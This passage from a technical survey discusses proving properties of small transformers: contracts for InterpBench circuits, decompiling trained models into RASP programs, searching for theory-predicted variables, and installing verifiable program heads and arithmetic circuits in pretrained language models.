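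The prover also has to bound what the unused heads write. This is fairly easy in the first layer. A head outputs a weighted average, so along any direction its contribution lies between the smallest and largest values it could copy from a single position. With four letters, five positions and a beginning-of-sequence token, there are only 21 vectors it could copy from, so the prover can calculate the contribution for each one and take the range. If the unused heads' ranges add up to less than the margin in the MLP's contract, the proof can ignore everything else about those heads. If they don't, the contract may still hold, since a head that could copy very different values might in practice always average them to nearly the same result. In later layers a head could read many more vectors, and the bounds would have to account for everything earlier layers wrote.

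It is uncertain whether the margins are large enough. In InterpBench's `frac_prevs` model, swapping one of the components outside the circuit changed the output by at least 0.05 in 9% of cases, even though the model had scored 100% on the strict measure during training. The two tests may have used different samples or tolerances. Gupta and colleagues also replaced all the components outside the circuit with their average outputs at once. Only 84% of the answers then stayed within 0.25 of the original, a wide tolerance for a fraction between 0 and 1. They point out that replacing so many values at once can push a network into states it never normally reaches. But if these components contributed only constants, replacing them with their averages would change nothing, unless the constants differ between positions. A contract stating that each component stays close to a fixed value may therefore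 be false, or true only with a margin too wide to be useful.

### What a perfect score says about the failure rate

The 100% scores come from samples. The smallest validation sets had 4,000 inputs. If a network fails on a fraction $p$ of cases, the chance of seeing no failure in 4,000 independent trials is $(1-p)^{4000}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/4000} \approx 0.00075.$$

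So a perfect score on 4,000 independent trials shows, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.075%.

Even this bound is optimistic for InterpBench, because the researchers stopped training when the validation score reached 100% and so chose the final network partly for doing well on those inputs. A valid bound would need a fresh sample. According to Anders and Garriga-Alonso, the original code also tested only one component per validation batch, which leaves fewer trials for each component.

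More importantly, a contract would rule out worst-case failures, whereas a bound on the average failure rate does not. Suppose a version of `frac_prevs` for 20 letters gave a wrong answer for every string that starts with ten x's. With four letters in the vocabulary, about one random string in a million starts this way, and a sample of 4,000 would miss the problem 99.6% of the time. But anyone who wanted to make the network fail could do so every time with such a string.

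For the smallest models, we could test every swap of every component. The five-letter `frac_prevs` model has 1,024 possible inputs, which give about a million pairs of base and source, few enough for a computer to check. Testing them all would settle whether the network matches the program under single swaps, but it wouldn't prove the contracts from the first example. The averaging head's contract covers any flag within 0.15 of the correct value, while swaps only test the values that the flags actually take. At 20 letters there are about $10^{24}$ pairs, which is too many to test.

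Nobody seems to have proved a contract for an InterpBench model. In their survey of related work, Tan and colleagues mention one formal approach that proves lower bounds on a small model's accuracy from an account of how it works, and another that uses a solver to find circuits with guarantees. Neither starts from a network trained to follow a known program. The `frac_prevs` model would be a natural one to try first, because we already have a proof for its compiled version and could see which steps fail without the zeros.

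## Trained transformers translated back into RASP

InterpBench's networks follow known programs because their training penalised every departure from them. Ordinary training has no such penalty, so a network trained only on a task may not have parts that a short program could describe. Two groups looked for such parts. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues translated whole networks into programs in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026). Lu, Schmidt and Zhao took a program from theory and searched trained networks for its variables in *Do Transformers Learn What Theory Predicts?* (2026).

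### Earlier ways to get a program from weights

Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, generated about 533,000 random RASP programs of 5 to 12 lines, compiled each one with Tracr, and trained a decompiler to predict the program from the weights, one piece at a time. On 1,000 new models, it reproduced 30% of the programs exactly when it received the correct earlier pieces at every step. When it used its own earlier predictions instead, it reproduced 26% exactly, and 73% of its programs were functionally equivalent to the originals. But the decompiler was given only Tracr's sparse weights, so these results provide little evidence about learned models. It also had about a thousand times as many parameters as the models it decompiled.

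Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, instead modified the transformer so that the trained network converts directly into a program. As *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) explains, they gave each variable its own part of the residual stream, as Tracr does, and trained a probability distribution over discrete weights. This makes verification much easier, and *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) cites a tool that encodes such programs as logical formulas for Z3, a general-purpose solver. However, the restrictions make training harder. The networks performed worse on longer inputs, and on many tasks training failed to find a perfect program, even though a person could write one within the same restrictions. The larger programs could also be hard to understand.

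### Rewriting a transformer exactly

Huang and colleagues translate small GPT-2-style transformers, trained in the usual way, into D-RASP, a dialect of RASP that keeps the softmax. In D-RASP, `select` gives each pair of positions a score of any size, and `aggregate` takes an average weighted by the softmax of those scores, so positions can have unequal weights, unlike in ordinary RASP. Another instruction, `project`, turns a variable into scores for the possible next tokens.

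Layer normalization gets in the way of this translation, because it divides each vector by its own standard deviation. Huang and colleagues assume that a constant can replace this division:

$$\frac{x-\bar x}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x)+\epsilon}}\,\gamma+\beta \quad\Rightarrow\quad (x-\bar x)\,\gamma'+\beta$$

The right-hand side is linear apart from a constant, so the translation can absorb it into the weights next to it.

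The residual stream starts as a token embedding plus a position embedding. Let $t_i$ and $p_i$ be the one-hot vectors for the token and the position at place $i$, let $E$ and $P$ be the two embedding matrices, and let $M$ be the matrix that a head uses to compute scores. The score that place $i$ gives to place $j$ is then

$$(Et_i+Pp_i)^{T}M\,(Et_j+Pp_j),$$

and multiplying this out gives four terms:

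$$t_i^{T}(E^{T}ME)\,t_j+t_i^{T}(E^{T}MP)\,p_j+p_i^{T}(P^{T}ME)\,t_j+p_i^{T}(P^{T}MP)\,p_j.$$

Each term becomes one `select`. With an alphabet of 26 letters, $E^{T}ME$ is a 26-by-26 table, plus a few rows and columns for special tokens, however many dimensions the stream has. It lists how strongly each letter attends to each other letter. The head's output splits similarly into a weighted average of tokens and a weighted average of positions.

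This helps with modular proofs. In a compressed model or an InterpBench model, a prover first has to find out how the network stores each variable. Here the embeddings supply that information, and any overlap between directions in the stream appears as an entry in one of the tables. MLP outputs are an exception, because they keep the stream's own dimensions until a later step. Huang and colleagues prove that the D-RASP program gives the same outputs as the network on every input if the linear replacement for layer normalization is exact.

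The program is also very long, because it needs a separate variable for every path through the network. Each head makes an averaged copy of every existing variable, so one attention layer with four heads turns 2 variables into 10. Huang and colleagues then try to split each MLP into a separate function for each of its inputs, which doubles the number of variables to 20. Every further layer multiplies that number by 10, so four layers give 20,000 variables. Each head also needs a `select` for every pair of variables, so the number of lines grows about a hundredfold per layer. A one-layer model with four heads takes 56 lines, and a four-layer model takes 16,201,616.

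### Cutting the program down

Huang and colleagues then remove everything the answer doesn't depend on. They put a gate on each connection and train the gates to keep the pruned model's output close to the original's while closing as many gates as possible. When a gate closes, a learned constant replaces the value that passed through it. To avoid writing out millions of lines, they first prune connections between whole heads and MLPs, then the paths through the remaining ones, and finally the individual `select` lines.

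Next they try to replace what is left with simple operations from a fixed library. For a `select`, the options include "attend to the same token" and "attend to the previous position". For an MLP, they include setting the largest entry of a vector to 1 and the others to 0. If nothing in the library fits an MLP, they interpret it by hand from examples of its inputs and outputs. They push the entries of the remaining tables towards whole numbers, with many of them zero.

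For finding the most frequent letter in a string, both the 56-line program and the one with 16 million lines shrank to three lines. Leaving out the treatment of special tokens, the program is

```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits1 = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

The empty list in the first line means all scores are equal, so `a1` holds each token's share of the input. For the string "cbab" with a marker at either end, b has a share of 2/6 at the final marker, and a and c have 1/6 each. The second line uses these shares as the scores for the answer, so the answer is b.

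This program would be easy to prove correct, and it suggests a contract for the trained head. The head has to spread its attention almost evenly. Suppose one letter occurs $k+1$ times and another $k$ times, and each weight is within a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the same value. The more frequent letter is sure to get the larger share if

$$(k+1)(1-\varepsilon) > k(1+\varepsilon),$$

which means that $\varepsilon$ must be below $1/(2k+1)$. For 75 occurrences against 74, the weights may vary by at most about 0.7%. Huang and colleagues did not check a bound of this kind.

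In a model that copies a list without repeated tokens, the extracted program has two attention steps. At each position, the first head records the previous token. A later head finds the position whose recorded token matches the current one and copies the token there. If the list is 14, 23, 6, 9 and the model has written 14 and 23, this head finds the position after 23 and copies the 6. This is the induction head mechanism, and each step has an obvious contract. The second contract has to assume that no token repeats, because otherwise several positions could match and the head would average their tokens.

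### Short programs and longer inputs

Zhou and colleagues conjectured in 2024 that some transformers keep working on inputs longer than any they trained on because a short RASP program solves the task. Huang and colleagues wanted to test this. The three-line program above has no reference to length, so a network that implements it should also work on longer strings. Earlier results, including those on parity, fit the conjecture, but nobody had shown that the successful networks contain such programs.

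Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of 51 to 150. They shifted the position numbers at random during training so that every position embedding would be trained. For each task they tried up to 108 combinations of settings and kept at least the model that did best on long inputs. They counted a translation as successful if, on at least 90% of random inputs of up to 150 tokens, every token it predicted matched the model's.

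The table shows the best model on long inputs for each of the 11 algorithmic tasks.

| Task | Accuracy up to 50 | Accuracy at 101–150 | Translation succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent letter | 100.0% | 99.7% | Yes |
| Most frequent bit | 100.0% | 100.0% | Yes |
| Most frequent bit in three interleaved strings | 100.0% | 97.9% | Yes |
| Sorting | 97.8% | 100.0% | Yes |
| Counting from one number to another | 100.0% | 99.3% | Yes |
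| Copying, no repeated token | 100.0% | 99.1% | Yes |
| Copying backwards, no repeated token | 100.0% | 99.6% | Yes |
| Copying, no repeated pair | 100.0% | 99.8% | Yes |
| Copying with repeats | 100.0% | 0.0% | No |
| Parity | 93.9% | 63.2% | No |
| Binary addition | 50.0% | 0.0% | No |

The last two rows are weak evidence for the conjecture, because those models had not fully learned the task even at the training lengths. Comparisons within a task are more convincing. Two one-layer counting models differed only in their learning rate, and both were perfect up to 50 tokens. Only the one with the lower rate could be translated into a short program, and it got 94.8% of the longest inputs right, while the other got none right. Similarly, a finished copying model could be translated, but not the version saved shortly before the end of training, which got 81.0% of the longest inputs right.

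Huang and colleagues tested whether the failed models have a simple program for short inputs and behave erratically only on long ones. They took six models that were nearly perfect up to 50 tokens but failed on longer inputs, and required the translated program to agree with the model only up to 50 tokens. Translation then worked for three models. For the other three, agreement was still close to zero after the researchers made layer normalization linear.

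The results on 17 formal languages were more mixed. Fourteen of the models worked on longer strings, but only nine of those were translated into programs. One of the nine models recognises well-nested parentheses up to four deep. Its head attends evenly to every symbol so far, which gives the shares of opening and closing parentheses, and its MLP allows the string to end only if the two shares are equal. Unlike the C-RASP program for parentheses, this model doesn't need a counter for violations, because it was trained only on valid strings. A contract for it would have to assume valid strings too.

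The model for the version with a depth limit of three has one layer, one head and 16 dimensions. It was perfect at all tested lengths, but translation failed. The models for depths 2, 4 and 12 all count parentheses, so I suspect this one does too. All failed translations in the study failed at the step that replaces layer normalization with a linear function, so a failure doesn't mean that a model has no short program. Huang and colleagues also pruned the failed models with the original layer normalization in place, and most still needed a large share of their connections. That supports their view that many of these models really are more tangled.

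For these tasks, a model that works on long inputs usually contains a short program, though not necessarily the one a person would expect. Two models that copy lists without repeated pairs use different methods, and one of them stores every group of three tokens in a very large variable. Saldyt and Kambhampati's breadth-first networks also did well on larger graphs without following the compiled algorithm.

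### What 90% agreement leaves unproved

The 90% threshold is stricter for some tasks than for others. If a model has to copy 150 tokens and its errors are independent, 90% agreement on whole outputs requires about 99.93% agreement on each token. The threshold is much easier to pass when the answer is one token. Suppose a program that finds the most frequent bit ignores the first bit of the string and breaks ties at random. On random 101-bit strings, its answer is wrong only when the vote is 51 to 50 and the first bit is in the majority, and then only half the time. The program would agree with a perfect model about 96% of the time, although a contract stating that the program counts every bit would be false.

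We can also show that an extracted program and its model differ. In exact arithmetic, the three-line program finds the most frequent letter in every string that has one. The one-layer model was right on 98.4% of strings of 101 to 150 letters, so it disagrees with the program on about 1.6% of them. We could prove that the program is always right, but the same claim would be false of the model.

The final, readable version can be less accurate than the pruned version, which Huang and colleagues used to judge success before they substituted simple operations from the library. For a two-layer model of the interleaved task, agreement fell from 92% after pruning to 80% after substitution. Agreement for a four-layer model of the same task stayed at 97%.

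The kind of model checker that Jiang and colleagues used for C-RASP could also check some extracted programs. Huang and colleagues prove that D-RASP programs compute exactly what C-RASP programs compute if they have no position variables, use rounded values and meet certain restrictions on their tables. But a property proved for the program would carry over to the network only if the two always agree. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2026) prove in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* that deciding whether two transformers are equivalent is EXPSPACE-complete. No method can therefore check equivalence efficiently for all transformers, though checking particular small ones may still be manageable.

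The exact rewriting suggests a more practical way to close the gap. Before pruning, the program matches the network except for layer normalization, so a prover could try to bound what the removed lines contributed. For example, the line `project(pos)` adds an amount to each letter's score that depends only on the position, and a table lists all the possible amounts. If the removed lines together shift each score by less than half the difference between the top two scores, they cannot change the answer. Removed `select` lines would also need a softmax bound, and the proof would have to bound the error from making layer normalization linear. When the task is to find the most frequent letter, the difference between the top two scores can shrink in proportion to $1/N$ on inputs of length $N$, so a bound like this would hold only up to some length. As far as I know, nobody has tried this approach.

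### Searching for a program that theory prescribes

Lu and colleagues chose their program before looking at the network. The task is to add one to a binary number, and the program is in B-RASP, a dialect in which every value is true or false. For each output bit, the program has three stages:

1. Copy the input bit at the same place.
2. Compute the carry, which is 1 if all the lower bits are 1.
3. Flip the copied bit if the carry is 1.

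For the input 1011, the carries from left to right are 0, 1, 1 and 1, so the output is 1100.

They trained transformers with two layers, two heads per layer and a 128-dimensional residual stream on numbers of 8 to 24 bits. All the networks got every test number right, from five random starting points at each length. To look for the three variables, Lu and colleagues used distributed alignment search. This is an interchange intervention that swaps a single direction in the residual stream and leaves the rest alone. If $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the vectors for the base and source inputs, and $r$ is a vector of length 1, the new vector is

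$$h = h_b + \big(r\cdot(h_s-h_b)\big)\,r.$$

Gradient descent adjusts only $r$, not the network's weights, so that the network's output after the swap matches the program's as often as possible. Lu and colleagues did this separately for each variable, output position and location in the network, training on 2,000 pairs of inputs and testing on 1,000 others. The table gives the agreement for 16-bit numbers.

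| Location | Copied bit | Carry | Output bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, after attention | 98% | 53% | 52% |
| Layer 1, after MLP | 83% | 96% | 59% |
| Layer 2, after attention | 72% | 69% | 64% |
| Layer 2, after MLP | 66% | 92% | 97% |

Each variable scored highest where the program predicts it, and the best scores were at least 95% for every length. In an untrained network, all three variables scored about 50%. When Lu and colleagues replaced the last stage with a wrong rule, such as "output 1 only if the bit and the carry are both 1", the output's score fell to about 52%. During training, the network memorised its examples by about step 1,800 but didn't get new numbers right until about step 18,600. In between, the variables appeared in order, with the copied bit emerging around step 14,500, the carry around 16,000 and the output around 17,200.

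Linear probes, a simpler method, would have been misleading here. They recovered all three variables from the network with at least 97% accuracy, but swapping values along the probes' directions gave the program's answer only 68 to 82% of the time. A direction can carry information about a variable even if later layers use a different one, and a contract has to describe the direction they use.

The three stages still omit at least one module. An MLP handles each position separately, so it cannot compute a carry until an attention head has collected the lower bits, or at least some summary of them. In the program Lu and colleagues describe, attention only copies one bit. A modular proof would need another contract for whatever collects the rest of this information.

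The reported scores also don't seem to match the sampling method. Lu and colleagues write that they sampled pairs uniformly from inputs on which the tested variable differs. In random numbers, the carry is almost always 0 at the higher places, so the output bit there almost always equals the copied bit. By my calculation, the direction for the copied bit should therefore have scored about 90% for the output after the first attention layer, not 52%. The reported scores would make sense if the carry was 1 in about half the test inputs, so they may have balanced the inputs without saying so. That is hard to do at the highest places, because only two of the 65,536 16-bit numbers produce a carry into the first bit. At the last place, the carry is always 1, so no pair can differ in it.

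Rare carries also limit what the accuracy results show. Lu and colleagues drew 50,000 random 24-bit numbers for training and testing. Only two of the 16.8 million possible numbers carry into the first bit, so the sample almost certainly contained neither, and a network that got both wrong would still have scored 100%.

### From small models to language models

Both studies found parts of ordinarily trained networks that do what a short program would do. Earlier comparisons could not show this because they measured only accuracy. All the networks were small, and each had learned a single formal task. In a summary for the project's website, Bakalova (2026) concludes that trained transformers do implement short algorithms for "small models and simple tasks".

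Huang and colleagues think a short RASP program is unlikely to describe a whole language model, because the training data are so varied. They find it plausible that language models contain smaller programs for particular tasks, and they point to induction heads, which work like the extracted copying program and have been found in real language models. Running the same method on a larger network would not be enough to find others. By their formula, the full D-RASP program for a model with 12 layers and 12 heads, the size of GPT-2 small, has about $6 \times 10^{32}$ lines. Pruning in stages avoids writing out all these lines, but it depends on most connections being unnecessary and on layer normalization being close to linear. The second condition may be achievable, since other researchers have fine-tuned language models up to GPT-2 XL to work without ordinary layer normalization, with little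 loss in performance. A proof would then apply to the fine-tuned model, not the original. The method also assumes a separate embedding for each position, which most newer language models don't use.

Lu and colleagues note that distributed alignment search already works at the scale of language models, but leave open whether a large network that does many tasks would also keep each variable in one direction. The addition test by Mueller and colleagues suggests that such a network may not separate its variables as cleanly. Swapping the carry often failed to change the answer as the program predicted, even though their search could use several directions at once.

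## Programs installed in pretrained language models

Researchers can install a short program in a language model instead of looking for one already there. The network then has a module with a known function, surrounded by learned parts that nobody designed. A proof about such a network has to show both that the module is correct and that the network uses it, because the learned parts might disturb the module's values or compute the same function themselves, leaving the module unused.

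### Replacing attention heads with short programs

Neel Somani's *Towards Verifiable Transformers* uses two small tasks. In quote closing, the model must close a quotation with the kind of mark that opened it, single or double. The bracket task is the same, but with square and curly brackets. Somani extracts a circuit by keeping some edges between components and zeroing the contributions of the rest. A solver then checks four properties of the circuit on a fixed list of prompts.

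| Property | What the solver checks |
|---|---|
| Equivalence | On every prompt, the circuit makes the same choice as a reference program |
| Invariance | Changing irrelevant parts of the prompt doesn't change the choice |
| Edge necessity | For every edge, deleting it changes the choice on at least one prompt |
| Robustness | The choice stays the same if each number in the final residual stream vector shifts by up to $\epsilon$ |

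The "choice" is only between the two closing marks. A circuit can pass even if some other word has a higher score than both.

Robustness is easy to calculate if there is no normalization before the output. The score of each mark $t$ is then a linear function $u_t \cdot r + b_t$ of the final vector $r$. If the circuit's choice $y$ leads the other mark by $m$, shifting every entry of $r$ by at most $\epsilon$ can reduce the lead by at most $\epsilon\lVert u_y - u_t\rVert_1$, where the norm adds up absolute values. The choice is therefore safe exactly when

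$$m > \epsilon\,\lVert u_y-u_t\rVert_1 .$$

With a lead of 3 and a norm of 200, for example, it is safe for shifts below 0.015.

Somani began with a transformer of about 8,000 parameters and 128 possible inputs per task. Circuits with three edges for quotes and six for brackets passed all four checks. The model used sparsemax instead of softmax, which sets many attention weights to exactly zero and makes the weights easier for a solver to handle. But an attention head still multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, which is hard to encode. Somani therefore replaced the attention patterns of the circuit's heads with short programs that select positions by their tokens and their places in the sequence. Such a program could, for example, attend to quotation marks. The resulting program head still copies values through ordinary matrices, which training can adjust.

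### Training that bypasses the program

Installing the programs disturbed the small model, so Somani retrained it. Its behaviour recovered almost perfectly, but the model had learned to do the task without the programs.

This is partly because the training loss depends only on the final scores. If the correct mark needs a lead of 1 and the program head contributes 0.6, gradient descent can strengthen the head's output or build up the missing 0.4 elsewhere, and the loss is the same either way. With more training, other parts of the model can supply the whole lead. A contract stating that the program head attends to the right positions would still be true, but it would no longer explain the model's answer.

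Somani next changed the training so that each program head mattered individually, but the mechanism moved to a later head. The small circuits passed all four checks only after Somani replaced that head with a program too and penalised bypassing the heads, individually and together, in both the full model and the circuit.

This approach failed in a model the size of GPT-2 small. Two runs of 10,000 steps did not reach exact agreement with the reference program. A corrected version reached it, but removing both of its program heads together changed none of its choices.

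Part of the bypass existed before the retraining. Somani took the model from before any programs were installed and switched off the two attention heads that the programs would replace. The model still chose correctly on 1,256 of 1,280 prompts, so it already had another route to the answer. Retraining extended that route to the remaining 24 prompts.

### Freezing everything except the program

Somani's remedy was to freeze every parameter outside the program heads and train only the matrices through which these heads copy values. Hashes of the frozen parameters, a kind of digital fingerprint, confirm that they didn't change. If we set a program head's output to zero, its trained matrices have no effect on anything else. So if $L$ is the operation of removing the program heads,

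$$L(M_{\text{after}})(x) = L(M_{\text{before}})(x)$$

for every input $x$, where $M_{\text{before}}$ and $M_{\text{after}}$ are the model before and after this training. Training cannot create a new bypass, because a bypass would show up as a change in the model without its programs. The guarantee needs no solver and isn't limited to the list of prompts.

The old route remains, however. After this training, the full model chose correctly on all 1,280 prompts. Without the program heads, it still chose correctly on 1,256, so it depends on the programs for only 24.

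### A three-edge circuit at the scale of GPT-2

Somani also removed layer normalization from the larger model by gradually replacing all 25 instances with fixed linear maps during 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. This raised the loss on web text by only 0.0087, to 3.2056. The starting model already used sparsemax and a simpler activation function, which had raised the loss by 0.0629 compared with an ordinary version, so all the changes made for easier verification raised it by 0.0716 in total.

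Before installing programs, Somani had searched this model for existing circuits and tested each one on new prompts. The bracket circuit was right on 247 of 256 prompts in the first round and 255 of 256 in the second. In the third round it was right on all 512, but only because it had grown to 340 edges and included all 144 attention heads. A circuit that includes every head gives a prover no useful boundary. A quote circuit with 17 edges missed one prompt of 512. The two tasks need the same steps, so Somani attributes the difference to how the model happens to distribute them.

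For the final proof, Somani dropped new prompts and specified a fixed list of 1,280, half for each kind of quotation mark. After Somani trained the program heads with everything else frozen, the extracted quote circuit had three edges, from the embedding to the first MLP, from there to one program head, and from that head to the output. All four properties held on the whole list, and the check took 67 seconds. Deleting any one edge made the circuit wrong on 640 prompts. The least robust choice could withstand shifts of about 0.015.

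For each prompt, the verifier evaluates the whole circuit in exact fractions and compares the two final scores. The proof is therefore not modular, since the MLP and the program head have no separate contracts. The robustness property comes closest to a contract, because it guarantees the same choice whenever the final vector is near the circuit's. This guarantee would extend to the full model if everything outside the circuit shifted each entry of that vector by less than about 0.015. That seems unlikely, since the rest of the network uses the same vector for all its other predictions. The full model's perfect score on the list therefore comes from testing, whereas the circuit's is proved.

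Somani acknowledges that the verified circuit belongs to a purpose-built model and that the claim covers only a finite list of prompts and a choice between two tokens. Somani also acknowledges a counterexample outside the list and the lack of a verified circuit for the bracket task at this scale. Running the circuit on the 1,280 prompts would also have established that its choices were right, so the proof mainly adds the robustness result, which covers infinitely many shifted vectors.

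### Arithmetic in dimensions of its own

Two projects from November 2026 add compiled circuits to pretrained language models while leaving the original computation largely intact. *A CPU Inside an LLM*, by Tanmay Sah, installs circuits for addition, subtraction and multiplication in IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B. Both models have a residual stream of 2,560 dimensions. Sah adds 1,140 dimensions to Granite and 2,555 to Qwen to hold the circuits' values. Inside the layers, all weights between the old and new dimensions are zero, which keeps the two sets separate much as Tracr gives each variable its own directions.

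As in Tracr's models, the zeros would be enough only without normalization, and both hosts use RMSNorm, which divides the whole vector by its root mean square. Even dimensions that hold only zeros matter, because they lower the average. A vector $h$ has a root mean square of $\lVert h\rVert/\sqrt{d}$ in $d$ dimensions and $\lVert h\rVert/\sqrt{d+K}$ after we add $K$ zeros. Sah corrects for this by multiplying the old dimensions' normalization weights by

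$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{d+K}},$$

which is about 0.83 for Granite. Without the correction, Qwen's accuracy on a set of school science questions fell from 93% to 39%.

When the circuit's own values aren't zero, they still increase the divisor slightly. Sah proves that, apart from a tiny term that comes from a constant in RMSNorm, this changes what the host reads by a relative amount of at most

$$\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\lVert h_{\text{circuit}}\rVert^2}{\lVert h_{\text{host}}\rVert^2}.$$

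If the circuit's squared length is 1% of the host's, the change is at most 0.5%. This bound covers only one normalization step, so a proof about the whole host would have to track the changes through dozens of layers.

The host disturbs the circuit much more. Its values largely determine the normalization divisor, which can vary more than 250-fold, so the circuit might store a 7 and read 0.1 at one token and 25 at another. Sah therefore stores a reference value of 1 beside each number. Normalization multiplies both by the same unknown factor $\lambda$, so the circuit reads $\lambda$ and $\lambda x$ and can recover $x$ by dividing the second by the first.

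An MLP has no division instruction, but Sah's circuits approximate one using the identity

$$\frac{v}{r}=\frac{12}{\pi^2}\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\mathrm{SiLU}(-e^{u}r)\,(-e^{u}v)\,du,$$

where $r=\lambda$, $v=\lambda x$ and SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. The MLP replaces the integral with a sum over a few dozen neurons whose scales grow exponentially. If $\lambda$ doubles, different neurons do most of the work, but their total hardly changes. At the spacing Sah uses, replacing the integral with a sum causes a relative error below 0.001%, provided the scales cover a wide enough range.

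### Clearing a dimension before reusing it

Because layers only add to the residual stream, an old value of 7 left in a dimension would turn a newly written 1 into 8. Sah's compiler can avoid this by never reusing a dimension, or it can clear the old value first. To clear it, each of five layers subtracts 31/32 of what is left, so the remainder is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{32}\right)^5 = 2^{-25} \approx 3\times 10^{-8}$$

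of the original. A contract for the new value would assume that its dimension starts close to zero, and the clearing layers would guarantee this. On Granite, reuse cut the width of a circuit for logical formulas from 296 dimensions to 274, at the cost of 555 extra clearing operations.

Rounding is a greater danger. When the circuit multiplies two numbers, it adds up a column of digits and calculates how much to carry. The carry is correct if the error in the sum is below 0.5. For sums up to 81, Sah proves that the error stays below 0.15 in 32-bit arithmetic. Language models usually run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with much lower precision. The bound then rises to 1.43, which is too high to guarantee a correct carry. Granite's circuit once computed −348 × 29 as −9,082 instead of −10,092 because of one wrong carry. Running only the circuit in 32-bit arithmetic fixed all the carry errors that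 Sah found.

### Correct circuits and wrong answers

Sah tested the circuit for logical formulas on every possible formula of one form. Each formula joins three true-or-false values, any of which may be negated, with two operators chosen from "and", "or" and "exclusive or", which gives 8 × 8 × 9 = 576 formulas. Both models answered all of them correctly in three prompt formats. A smaller circuit that computes the majority and parity of five bits also passed every case.

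Six-digit arithmetic has trillions of possible problems, so Sah sampled 1,200. In bfloat16, the circuit's result was correct every time in Qwen and 99.2% of the time in Granite. The model's final written answer was correct 99.5% of the time for Qwen and 97.1% for Granite. For 10 + −8, Qwen's circuit produced the correct 2 and switched off, but the language model then appended a 0. The circuit had satisfied its contract, but a correct answer also required the language model to stop after the 2, and no contract covers the language model.

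An earlier version of the Granite circuit wrote one digit per token, but Granite normally groups up to three digits into a token. With this version, accuracy on 60 mathematical word problems fell from 68% to 37%. In 18 of the 19 problems that Granite newly got wrong, the circuit's arithmetic was correct but Granite misread the result. In one case, it read 64, written as two tokens, as 6.4. When the circuit used Granite's normal grouping, accuracy rose to 70%.

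As far as the tests could measure, the host models kept their other abilities. Across 4,392 questions, Granite's accuracy went from 56.5% to 56.9% and Qwen's from 66.1% to 66.4%. The circuit never switched on in 10,400 prompts outside its scope, such as dates, computer code and news articles. However, the models' text did change. When they continued 80 prompts for 48 tokens, Granite's text was identical to before on 40 prompts and Qwen's on 62. A contract under which the circuit leaves the host's text unchanged would therefore be false, but one that allowed small changes in the host's token probabilities might be true.

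Sah's mathematics is modular, with separate theorems for the division step, the movement of values between tokens, and the added dimensions, each under stated assumptions about the size of the values. But no theorem combines these results into a guarantee for the whole calculator. Sah also notes that the accompanying scripts check constants and particular cases and are not machine-checked proofs.

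### A story generator inside a chat model

In *LM²*, Chawla and Dhiman (2026) install a learned module, a small network that writes children's stories one character at a time. They trained it under tight restrictions, compiled it into 40 layers, and placed those before the 24 layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B. Qwen answers ordinary messages and passes requests for stories to the small network.

The restrictions make the arithmetic exact in bfloat16, which can represent every whole number from −256 to 256. Each hidden neuron adds whole numbers and outputs 1 if the sum $z$ reaches a threshold $\theta$, and 0 otherwise. Two ReLUs compute this as $\mathrm{ReLU}(z-\theta+1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(z-\theta)$, the same kind of step as in Tracr's numerical MLPs.

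In the first layer, each neuron adds 24 numbers between −7 and 7, so $z$ has a range of at most 336. In the other hidden layers, each neuron has at most 500 nonzero weights, all 1 or −1. If the range is at most 511, either this formula or its mirror image keeps every number within the exact limits, provided the compiler also splits up the longer sums.

The resulting argument is modular, with one contract per layer. If a hidden layer receives the correct zeros and ones, it outputs the correct zeros and ones, as in the network Zhang and colleagues constructed for logic puzzles. Together, the contracts imply that the compiled layers match the small network's integer version. They don't imply that the network's stories make sense, and the fictional characters become inconsistent within a few sentences. The restrictions may also have made the network worse at predicting text. It scores 1.145 bits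 per character, compared with 0.894 for an unrestricted small story model (lower is better).

Chawla and Dhiman use token type to keep the circuit and its host model separate. Every part of the circuit outputs exactly zero on ordinary text, and a flag stops the host's layers from adding anything to the residual stream on story characters. InterpBench used a training loss to discourage interference, whereas Chawla and Dhiman set the weights to prevent it. Some interference remains possible because the host's attention layers still store keys for the story characters. These keys help determine where later tokens attend, so a story could still affect the host's later output.

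In tests, the story generator matched its integer version for 300 characters, both alone and after a conversation. The host continued 15 of 16 prompts exactly as before, and the host in a version built on the larger Qwen3.5-4B did so on 11 of 16. Chawla and Dhiman say these checks do not cover every possible sequence.

### Proofs about fully learned networks

Researchers have also proved properties of networks without installed programs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to find the largest of four integers from 0 to 63. They found that the head copies what it attends to and attends more to larger numbers, with attention growing by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one. They then proved lower bounds on accuracy over all 16.8 million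 possible inputs.

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Runs every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Treats the parts of the network separately | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Also uses the learned mechanism to simplify the parts | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |

The second proof separates the head's attention scores, the values it copies and the direct path from the last input to the output. It then has to check only sequences with at most three different numbers. This takes about four million times fewer operations than running every input and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. The proof is modular in that it bounds parts of the network separately and combines the bounds, but its guarantee is weaker than a contract because it allows the network to fail on a small share of inputs.

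An input with one 41 and three 40s shows why the proven accuracy is lower than the models' actual accuracy. The 41 gets about 53% of the attention and the 40s together get 47%. Copying a number raises its score above the others by about 21.7 on average, so the 41 should lead by roughly 21.7 × 0.07, or 1.5. But the direct path also adds numbers of around 2.5 to the scores. These rarely change the answer in the real models, but a proof that uses only their size must allow for the case where they all work against the 41, so it cannot certify this input.

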